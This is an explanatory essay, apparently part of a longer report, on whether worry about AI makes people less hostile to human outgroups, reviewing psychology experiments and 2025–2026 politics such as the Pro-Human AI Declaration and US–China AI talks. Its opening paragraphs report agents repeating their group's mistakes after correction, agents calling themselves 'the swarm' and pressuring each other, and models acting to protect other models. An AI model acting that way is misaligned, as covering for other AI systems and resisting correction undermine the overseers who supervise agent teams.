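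When a model's own group gave a wrong answer, a single correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to go along with the group, at an average rate of 21.4 percent compared with 16.7 percent without the outsider. The increase was smallest when the outsider was human, but any increase is worrying for people who supervise teams of agents, because correcting an agent could make it more likely to repeat its group's mistake.

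Group identities seem easy to assign to AI models. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) gave older models a short description of a person with strong individualist or collectivist values. On average, the models' shift away from the opposite values was about three times as large as their shift toward the assigned ones. If a short description can do this, whoever writes an agent's instructions has a lot of influence over whom it treats as "us".

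The instructions may not be the only source, though. Soffer and colleagues describe a 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents began to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another hard to follow the group's norms. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the name deserves attention because people associate swarms with collective intelligence but also with stupid or destructive behaviour. In other experiments, reported by Fortune, models acted to protect other models, and the researchers could not tell whether this was "AI solidarity" or a general reluctance to harm other agents. The swarm is better evidence of a shared identity than any allocation of points, because nobody had set out to test for one. But the group name alone does not show that the agents saw humans as an outgroup.

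## Does awareness of machines make people less hostile to other humans?

The contrast argument predicts that people who are thinking about robots will be kinder to immigrants and religious minorities. The rival prediction is that fear of losing their jobs will make them more hostile. Psychologists published evidence for both predictions in 2020. Jackson and colleagues reported that thinking about robot workers reduced prejudice. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reported that people who worried more about automation tended to be more hostile to immigrants.

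### Robots and prejudice

Jackson's team ran six studies and recruited many participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. In Study 1, 181 people rated how anxious they felt about robots and about four groups: immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. They also said which of these groups they would refuse to live near, and whether they agreed with statements such as "immigrants have been pushing too fast for recognition". Those who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced on all three measures, but the correlations were weak, between −0.16 and −0.25.

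Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers adjusted the scores. When they controlled for age, gender and conservatism, they first subtracted each person's average answer, because some people give high numbers to everything. This correction is common, but it tends to make a person's remaining scores move in opposite directions. If someone gave only two answers, one would always be as far above their average as the other was below it.

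In Study 2, an experiment, some participants read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking human jobs, and others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which said that robots would never be able to do most human jobs. Among the 323 people in the analysis, those who read the first article would refuse an average of 0.38 of the four groups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 among those who read the second. They were also anxious about fewer groups. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations and barely statistically significant, while a smaller difference in ethnocentrism was not significant.

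The researchers excluded 75 people who answered questions about the articles wrongly. One question asked whether robots held more or fewer jobs than in 2000. Someone who had skipped the reading would probably guess "more", which was right for one article and presumably wrong for the other. The exclusions may therefore have removed careless readers from one group but not the other. The study also had no neutral article, so the groups might have differed because the reassuring article raised prejudice, not because the alarming one lowered it.

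Study 3 dealt with the second problem by hardly mentioning robots. Its 599 participants rated how they would feel about people from the four groups marrying one of their children, running their company, holding political office, operating on them or commanding the armed forces. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and this half rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. This might be solidarity, but people who have just given a robot 10 points may feel that 50 is too low for an immigrant. Participants did not rate their own group, so the gap between how they felt about their own group and the others might not have narrowed.

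In Study 4, 729 participants each imagined being the treasurer of a future community and looked at photographs of its workers, who were White, Black or Asian. They divided bonuses among the workers from a budget that allowed an average of $100 each. When all the workers were human, Black workers received an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When the community also included robots of roughly equal status, the gap was $1.29, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between White and Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but this change could easily be chance. The money was imaginary, but this is probably the best of the six studies, because participants were unlikely to notice that it compared their treatment of different races.

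### Does feeling human explain the effect?

The last two studies tested whether robots reduce prejudice by increasing identification with humanity. In Study 5, 583 people wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt anxious, or what they had eaten for breakfast. They then placed each of 12 groups, including Muslims, gay people and political extremists, either in a box with themselves or in a separate one. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in their own box than the other participants did, but they showed no less prejudice.

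Jackson's team nevertheless reported an indirect effect. Each extra group in a person's box went with 0.12 points less anxiety about outgroups on a seven-point scale, so robots, by adding one group, should have reduced anxiety by 0.12 points. Anxiety was actually 0.05 points higher overall, a difference too small to mean anything. The calculation also assumes that including more groups makes people less prejudiced. But the researchers did not assign people to include more groups, and a person who puts Muslims and immigrants in the same box as themselves was presumably less prejudiced to begin with. Jackson's team suspected that the overall effect was missing because of chance, or because the sorting task had distracted people from what they had written.

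Study 6 measured 607 participants' closeness to humanity more simply, with the overlapping circles. Those in the robot condition first read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking jobs and running for office. They felt closer to humanity and rated outgroups 5.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the effect was similar among White, Black and Hispanic participants. But the text also told them to consider "how you might feel about other humans" if robots became more common, which comes close to telling them what the researchers hoped to find.

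The pooled effect was 0.26 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Effects this small can matter if they are widespread and lasting, but researchers can easily produce them by accident through their choice of words, scales and exclusions. Jackson's team reduced this risk in Studies 3, 4 and 6 by preregistering them, which means publishing their predictions and design beforehand.

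No other team seems to have repeated these experiments directly. They were also published almost three years before ChatGPT, when few participants would have had a long conversation with a machine. Participants saw robots in photographs, read about them in newspaper articles or imagined them as candidates for marriage. More recent experiments in China have been less encouraging. People who felt threatened by robots became less inclined to help others, apparently because they felt anxious about the future of humans as a group.

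### Automation and immigrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz drew on 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven used existing surveys from the United States and Europe, conducted between 1986 and 2017. Throughout this period, people who thought automation was more harmful to workers also tended to view immigrants more negatively. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that the relationship held after adjusting for political ideology and for worries about inflation, trade unions and companies moving jobs abroad. Pessimism about work is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. Even so, people in a declining industrial town might come to dislike both robots and immigrants without either attitude causing the other.

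Four further studies, some of them experiments, linked concern about automation to support for restricting immigration. People who worried about automation were more likely to see immigrants as a realistic threat, for example to jobs, and as a symbolic threat to the country's values. The link to symbolic threat is surprising, because automation has no obvious bearing on whether immigrants share Americans' religious beliefs. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that automation also changes what work means, including the ideal of getting ahead through hard work and self-reliance. People who feel they are losing their way of life may not distinguish carefully between automation and immigration as causes.

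In the final experiment, participants decided what percentage of each kind of worker a company should lay off. In one version the company was restructuring some departments, and in the other it was adopting technology that would do many of its workers' tasks. Participants laid off a larger percentage of immigrants when the reason was automation. They may have felt more hostile to immigrants or assumed that immigrants did the routine jobs that machines would take over. Immigrants would lose more jobs in either case, but only the first explanation supports the claim that automation makes people hostile.

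Jackson and colleagues also found evidence against their own optimistic prediction. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in openly expressed prejudice. Rising unemployment explained part of this relationship. The comparison covers actual automation over decades, which no short experiment can reproduce, but countries that automate at different speeds also differ in many other ways.

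### A rival being or an economic shock

Jackson's team suggested a way to reconcile the two sets of results. When people think of robots as a distinct kind of being, such as humanoid workers in a factory, they may feel closer to other humans. When they think of automation as an economic change, such as self-checkout tills in a supermarket, they may think it makes them compete harder with other people. The team added that people also have to know what is happening, because a worker who loses a job to a machine without realising it may blame immigrants.

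The table shows how far the experiments fit this explanation.

| Experiment | How the researchers presented machines | Hostility to human outgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 2 | Robots taking human jobs | Slightly lower |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 3 | A humanoid robot as a possible in-law, boss or doctor | Lower |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 4 | Robot workers with photographs and near-equal status | Smaller gap between Black and White bonuses |
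| Jackson and colleagues, Study 5 | An essay on the growing robot workforce | No overall change |
| Jackson and colleagues, Study 6 | Robots marrying, working and running for office | Lower |
| Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, layoffs | Technology that automates workers' tasks | More immigrants laid off |

The three experiments that made robots most like beings all found less hostility, and the one with the most impersonal technology found more discrimination. Study 5 described robots as a workforce and found no change. This is roughly what the explanation predicts, but Study 2 is an exception, because its article was about lost jobs and yet its readers were less prejudiced than people who read that their jobs were safe. Perhaps the word "robot" is enough to make people imagine a being, whereas "automation" and "new technology" are not. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would describe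 the same job losses to everyone and vary only whether the new workers were humanoids with names or a software package.

Today's AI may fit both descriptions. A translator can spend the evening talking to a friendly chatbot with a name, then lose her job the next morning because her firm has subscribed to the same model. If the reconciliation is right, her attitude to immigrants may depend on which experience comes to mind when somebody mentions AI. Politicians would then have some influence over the effect, since they can talk about "the machines" or about "the economy".

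The type of threat may also matter. *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, by Miao, Liu and colleagues, reports three studies with 840 people, using scenarios such as war and air pollution. A common threat to resources reduced cooperation between groups, while a common threat to safety increased it. On this account, AI that takes jobs would divide people and AI that might kill them would unite them, whether or not they thought of it as a being. Study 2, the exception noted earlier, does not fit this account either, since jobs are a resource. But a person can cooperate with a group without feeling less prejudiced towards it, or feel less prejudiced without cooperating.

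### Experience of AI

Wang and Peng studied AI itself rather than robots, in surveys from June 2020 onwards. They distinguished AI exposure, which means using products that require little understanding, from AI experience, which means using products that take some knowledge or practice. Among 806 Chinese adults, experience correlated at 0.30 with how strongly people identified with humankind relative to China, while exposure had no significant relationship with it. In a later survey of 981 people, with controls for education, age and other factors, those with more exposure identified slightly less with humankind.

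This weakens the popular version of the hopeful argument, that the mere presence of machines unites people. Most AI users today type questions into a chat window and never learn how the system works, so they may be closer to Wang and Peng's exposed group than to their experienced one. Wang and Peng's participants were also unusually well informed. More than a quarter of the 981 had studied AI, and their average age was under 28. Students who choose an international technical field may already have felt less tied to their country.

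The survey of 981 people gives some support to Jackson's team. People who agreed more strongly that AI would replace almost all of our jobs also identified more with humankind relative to China. This relationship was about as strong as the one with AI experience. Wang and Peng didn't ask about immigrants or minorities, though, so these participants might still have blamed other people for the job losses.

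In a smaller comparison, experience with AI correlated with identification with humankind much more strongly among 87 people in the United States (0.71) than among 90 in China (0.36). Wang and Peng think that Western group identities depend more on categories and comparisons, and Eastern ones more on relationships. But they didn't subtract people's identification with their country in this comparison, so anyone who gave high ratings throughout would score high on both AI experience and identification with humankind. The American correlation is so high that this seems likely to be part of the reason for it.

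### Robots on our side

These studies mostly treat machines as separate from all human groups, but in practice machines often belong to one. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, put 81 students in New Mexico into teams of two humans and two robots, which competed to guess the prices of objects. After some rounds, each participant chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear, giving every player a different volume. The options ran up to 135 decibels, which a chart compared to a live rock band. The experimenter said the robots would find the noise about as unpleasant as humans would. In reality, nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

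The students gave softer blasts to their own team and, overall, to humans. But team membership had a larger effect, and they treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team. In half the sessions, the robots looked roughly human and introduced themselves in English, and in the other half they were beeping discs on wheels. Students' responses to the talking robots were closer to their responses to people.

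de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, studied feelings rather than noise. Participants played a game of quick reactions with a partner against another pair, and after each round they rated how good and how bad they felt about each player's result. They felt more empathy for teammates and took more pleasure in opponents' defeats. This was just as true when the player was a robot. The researchers had expected people to care more about which side the humans were on, but found no such difference. In the games with robots they reshuffled the teams every ten rounds, so loyalties that people had held for a few minutes were enough.

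A robot may therefore lead people to identify as human when it stands apart from everyone, and as members of the red team when it wears a red armband. The robots in Study 4 by Jackson's team worked alongside the whole community, which military robots do not. Fraune mentions squads of soldiers so attached to their bomb-disposal robots that they hesitated to send them into danger. The experiments give little reason to expect that the citizens of two countries would feel closer to one another if each country had AI that its citizens thought of as theirs.

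People also seem to sort AI models by politics. Tobias Wingen and his colleagues presented four studies with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany at a June 2026 meeting of European social psychologists, according to its programme, EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). People trusted a language model more when they thought its ideology was similar to their own, and telling them it was similar was enough to increase their trust.

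In a study presented by Terence Dores Cruz and his colleagues, participants reviewed an algorithm's recommendations about giving financial support to locals and immigrants, making more than 115,000 decisions in total. They often failed to correct the algorithm's errors and sometimes made them worse, and Democrats and Republicans each brought their own partisan biases. Participants still judged people by group while working with a machine, though the study did not test whether machines reduce hostility.

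### Machines that seem to feel

AI could also lower people's opinion of humans in general. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that people judge two things by the same standard when they seem alike. Suppose someone rates humans 90 out of 100 for having a mind, and an emotionally skilled robot 50. If the robot comes to seem part of the same broad category, its rating may rise to 55, but the rating for humans may fall to 85. When two things seem very different, people contrast them, and the ratings move further apart.

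In the first experiment described in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025), 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing their hot meals with shakes and housing them in tiny capsules. In another experiment, 280 people read about AI either with or without strong emotional abilities, learned of allegedly dehumanising conditions at Amazon, and then chose between an Amazon gift card and one from a rival shop. Those who had read about emotionally capable AI were more likely to choose Amazon.

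AI's effect on how people treat each other seems to depend on its emotional skill. In an experiment with 651 people, reading about an AI therapist increased dehumanisation, but reading about a brilliant AI diagnostician did not. In a company setting, 331 people could give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer-service staff. They gave less often if they had read that the company's virtual assistant adapted to customers' emotions. According to the paper's *Methodological Details Appendix*, people also gave less to charity after seeing AI agents that looked more human.

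The effect reversed when the robot was clearly superhuman. In another experiment with 451 participants, some learned that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. For them, the dancing version made people seem more human. This supports the claim that a machine has to be different enough from humans to unite them. It also suggests that a mathematical system nobody can follow would do more for human solidarity than a warm companion, though companies have good commercial reasons to sell the companion. Many of today's systems are both warm and impossible to follow, but the experiments tested that combination only with superhuman eyesight, not superhuman minds.

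Kim and McGill's work shows that humanlike machines can make people less considerate, but it doesn't show that they make people more hostile to other groups, because participants did not choose between groups. If AI made people think a little less of everyone, the gap between how they regard insiders and outsiders might stay the same.

### Threats to everyone

Experiments on common enemies give some support to the hopeful view. Flade found that people draw weaker lines between social categories when members of different groups share an enemy. The members didn't need to like each other, cooperate or have a common goal, and the effect appeared even when the participants were not in danger. This seems to fit AI, since most people who worry about it have not yet been harmed by it.

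But other conditions matter, including scarcity. Miao, Liu and colleagues found in *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat* that pandemics and earthquakes increased cooperation between groups when people thought resources were plentiful. If AI makes people richer, as many hope, they may therefore be more likely to unite against its dangers. They might respond very differently to a frightening accident if unemployment were high.

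*Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) concludes that existing relations between groups also determine whether a common threat helps or hurts cooperation. Many experiments use groups formed on the spot or groups with no serious quarrel, so they may exaggerate how much a common threat could improve cooperation between enemies with decades of grievances. The same threat could give friendly countries a reason to share research and hostile ones a reason to suspect sabotage.

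People may also respond to a global danger by becoming more attached to their nation. *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) reports three studies with 955 people that found this effect for threats to humanity in general. Wang and Peng found something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, a sample of Chinese people scored an average of 37.9 out of 45 for identification with China, and in June a different sample scored 41.4. Identification with humankind did not change significantly. The samples were small, however, and the state's handling of the epidemic probably also influenced the scores.

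People who identify with humankind may still blame foreigners for a shared danger. *Perceptions of the Targets and Sources of COVID-19 Threat* found that people who identified more with humankind were more likely to see the virus as a threat to other groups as well as their own. But they were just as likely as everyone else to see more distant groups as the source of the threat.

### Defending humanity without liking humans more

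People can also defend human identity by rejecting machines, without becoming any friendlier to one another. Across ten studies, *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) found that people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum feel that AI threatens human identity. They respond by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it. This reaction is stronger when AI outperforms humans and when both can do the task, but weaker when the task is dangerous.

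*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) links saying "we" instead of "I" to seeing AI as a greater threat. Group feeling may come before the fear. If so, some of the people in Study 1 who were anxious about robots but relaxed about immigrants may have thought of themselves as human before they thought about robots.

Ali Ladak and his colleagues developed a scale to measure substratism, their term for the tendency to give AI less moral concern because it is not biological. According to the June 2026 EASP programme, in five studies with 2,129 people, those who scored higher saw AI as more of a threat and put humans and animals ahead of it in moral decisions. But their scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices, so people who reject machines are probably not much more or less prejudiced against other humans than anyone else.

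### From attitude scales to politics

Almost all the experiments measured people's reactions within a single session. Repeated reminders about robots might have a stronger effect, or people might get used to robots and stop noticing them, as they did with lifts that no longer had human operators. Brief encounters can have lasting effects. Jeboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the effect was as strong two months later. But that chatbot argued against each person's own reasons for believing the theory, while most of the robot experiments only made people think about robots. The effects of a single political statement about AI, by contrast, had faded within about two months.

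Robots are also only one of many influences on attitudes. In Study 1, conservatism was about two and a half times as strongly related to ethnocentrism as anxiety about robots was. A party leader who talks about immigration every week is likely to influence voters more than an occasional thought about humanoid workers does. Participants in these experiments had no leader telling them how to interpret the robots.

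A small average effect can also hide a large political one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that thinking of AI as a rival made everyone 0.1 standard deviations less hostile to immigrants, while losing a job to AI made one worker in ten 0.5 standard deviations more hostile. A survey would show average hostility falling by 0.05 standard deviations. But the workers who lost their jobs would be 0.4 standard deviations more hostile than before, and a party could build a campaign around them. This is one way Jackson's laboratory results and the 37-country comparison could both be right.

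The scales may also miss political effects in the other direction. In the EASP programme, Pierce Veitch and his colleagues describe four studies of "AI race" rhetoric in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Warnings about a rival group's AI made people feel more threatened but did not make them more likely to say they supported weaker regulation. In a further study of 595 people, such warnings made participants more tolerant of a government's decision to revoke its AI rules and of the leader who made it, though they did not come to favour deregulation themselves.

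## Has concern about AI united political opponents and rival states?

Most people in the experiments sat alone at a computer for a few minutes, and few had to work with an opponent. In 2025 and 2026, politicians, unions, churches and governments had to respond to AI in public, sometimes alongside longtime opponents. Their behaviour is a harder test of whether worry about machines brings people together. The test is harder still for rival states than for opponents within one country, because a senator who loses a vote can try again next year, while a government that falls behind in AI may fear that it will never catch up.

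### One statement, many reasons to sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The first signatories included five Nobel laureates and two pioneers of modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

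Signing committed them to little, because the statement made one demand, did not say who would enforce it, and left everyone free to disagree about everything else. An earlier letter from the institute is a reason not to read too much into such lists of signatories. The 2023 letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who then started a competing laboratory, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

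### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The declaration of March 2026 required more agreement among its supporters because its text was long. According to the institute's own press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition drafted it over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, along with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals.

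Its 33 principles fall under five themes: keeping people in control of AI, preventing the concentration of power, protecting human experience, defending people's agency and liberty, and holding AI companies accountable. Companies would have to tell people whether they were dealing with a bot. Executives could face criminal charges for certain egregious harms. AI systems could not become legal persons.

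A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand has given the same status to a river. Supporters could want the ban on legal personhood for AI for different reasons. An evangelical might think that treating a machine as a person insults the human soul. A trade unionist might worry that a company whose software had injured someone would claim that the software was liable instead. Both can support the same clause without accepting each other's reasons.

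The declaration is written in the name of humanity, but its supporters mostly talked about Americans. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, described a movement of "ordinary Americans who are fighting for a human future". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted AI to serve the family and the American worker. Aguirre's institute also launched an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, costing up to $8 million. Focusing on Americans is a sensible way to influence American law. The common ingroup identity model would also predict it, because left and right can merge into a larger group, and the nation is the easiest one for them to adopt.

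### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought many of these people together at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The announced speakers included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the progressive congressman Greg Casar, several union leaders and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco (Curi, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026). The list also included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

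Most of the attention went to Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont. Beforehand, Sanders's spokesperson said the two men did not want to appear together or share the stage, and were not coordinating, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026). In the end they used the same stage, but separately. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people heard Sanders speak and Bannon follow him directly.

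They agreed that AI was out of control but disagreed about what to do. Sanders promised a bill with Casar to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, and hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China. "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China," he said.

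These plans conflict. A treaty needs Chinese officials to agree to it and, probably, Chinese scientists to help check that everyone is complying, but Bannon would treat the same people as an outgroup to expel. He would have reason to see Sanders's treaty as a surrender, and the expulsions he wants would make Beijing less likely to sign one.

### A shared identity or an alliance of convenience

If Sanders and Bannon shared a collective identity, each would care about the other's losses, and Sanders's spokesperson seemed keen to rule this out. In Dovidio and Gaertner's experiment, people in the merged group became more willing to help a former outsider with an unrelated chore, which suggests what a real merger would look like. The equivalent here would be a progressive union helping an evangelical church with something unrelated to AI.

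The coalition looks mostly like an alliance of convenience. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist who had opposed Sanders for years on health care and climate policy writes that an article by Sanders could have been the columnist's own. The columnist calls AI "a human issue" that is neither left nor right, but predicts that the two would quickly disagree about solutions because an advocate of limited government is reluctant to ask for new regulations.

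An alliance of convenience can still change the law. The economist Bruce Yandle called coalitions that want the same rule for opposite reasons "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they considered drinking sinful, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their own Sunday sales. Sanders and Bannon share a complaint but not a proposed law, so they can support the same petition but would struggle to agree on a bill.

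The coalition might do better on narrower demands, such as labels for bots and rules to protect children. In the institute's polling, 77 percent of Americans agreed that companies must not exploit children or harm them through emotional attachment to AI. That was the second most popular principle, and people can support it without taking a position on China.

Working together could also bring the allies closer. The Eagles and the Rattlers became friendlier after solving several problems together, and drafting 33 principles over several workshops is a similar task. But if the effect carries over, it would reach only the few dozen or few hundred people who took part, not the millions of voters who watch Bannon or support Sanders.

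The alliance has so far influenced speeches more than laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. In late November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to rein in the leading laboratories. Alex Bores, a New York politician on the assembly's programme, had lost a congressional primary that centred on AI safety. One of the firmer results came instead from teachers' unions. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi about their agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data from use in AI training. The unions could make that agreement because they were organised to bargain and sign agreements, which the pro-human coalition is not.

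### The machine or the companies

Il Foglio compares Sanders and Bannon with Churchill, who said he would ally himself with the devil to defeat Hitler. The newspaper is unsure whether their common enemy is AI or the "tech bros" who created it.

Sanders's concern began with the companies. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had in mind?* (2025) reports that he said at Georgetown University in November 2025 that the struggle over AI was about "who controls it and who benefits from it", not whether it was good or bad. By September 2026 he was also warning that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape control. The permanent ban he proposed goes beyond his earlier complaint about ownership, because it would rule out even a publicly owned superintelligence.

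Bannon focused more on the companies. "We're not doomers," he told the assembly, and he accused "the Oligarchs" of lying about the dangers and putting both the nation and mankind in jeopardy. The declaration also leans toward concern about the companies. Its call to keep humans in charge is mainly about the machines, but its points on concentrated power and accountability are mainly about the companies. Aguirre combined both concerns when he warned of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".

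Targeting companies helps the coalition but limits what it can become. Voters already know who Musk and Sam Altman are, and can picture them more easily than a system that escapes its laboratory. This recruits more people than a campaign against machines alone would. But the billionaires, engineers and shareholders are also human, so the "pro-human" side still has human opponents. Chris Hyams, a former head of the jobs website Indeed, argues in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that the danger comes from people who believe in speeding up technology on principle, so his account also describes a conflict between humans. He sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for limits on AI, which gives him an interest in presenting the opponents as a single camp.

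Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, was among the coalition's opponents. He rejected a moratorium, saying the United States would "lose the race to China". If he was right, concern about AI could not unite Americans without also uniting them with the Chinese government.

### What Washington and Beijing said before the summit

The two governments had already made some small agreements about AI. In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*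 (2026) announced that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House did not confirm the agreement.

In June Xi warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and in July he called on countries to cooperate to keep it under human control. American leaders were more focused on competing with China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz on the possibility of killer robots: "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Cruz was assuming that somebody would build such robots and saying who he would prefer it to be. His remark fits Fraune's experiment, in which students preferred the robots on their own team to the humans on the other team.

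On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk backed the idea that weekend. Amodei wrote that slowing development worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep withholding the most advanced chips from China, and democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they could slow down without being overtaken. There is some logic to this, but China would have to slow down while it is behind and trust the people who are keeping it behind.

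Beijing objected to the Anthropic CEO's essay calling for curbs on China's AI development. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China's security minister, Chen Yixin, accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back other countries' innovation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump also attacked the calls for a slowdown, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

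So Trump and Beijing each suspected that a slowdown would help the other's country. A slowdown by the United States or China alone would help the other, but a joint slowdown could not put both behind. Both suspicions about a joint slowdown would make sense only if each side expected the other to cheat or thought the rules would restrict its own side more. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the American government does think AI is risky, but that its main concern when dealing with China is technological competition.

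### What the September summit agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington from 24 September. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

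Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the channel as only an open line between Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical staff. Yang thinks it is based on the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis, and that this approach suits AI badly because nuclear weapons belong to a few states that keep them in known places, while AI models cross borders and run on ordinary companies' computers.

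Neither government promised to slow down. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not offer to slow down.

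### From Shenzhen to December

The next month, the Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi told Thomas Friedman that China and the United States should discuss AI standards that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Friedman had argued in May that AI was the two countries' common foe.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides should use their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents. Afterwards, he said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human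 control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained how it would work.

Even a well-drafted rule of this kind would require little, since a general can approve a computer's plan in seconds and still count as a human involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He worried that commanders under pressure would come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments specified which decisions humans must make.

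The day after the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". Two months earlier he had called the warnings a conspiracy. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) connects the change with growing technical outages in the United States, which led Trump to replace the White House cyber director. This is the best evidence from these months for the common-danger argument, since visible failures at home seem to have made a sceptical leader more willing to talk to a rival. But Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he gave no details of the guardrails.

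The two countries continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He may be right, and that would explain why the two countries could reach it, since neither had to slow its AI development.

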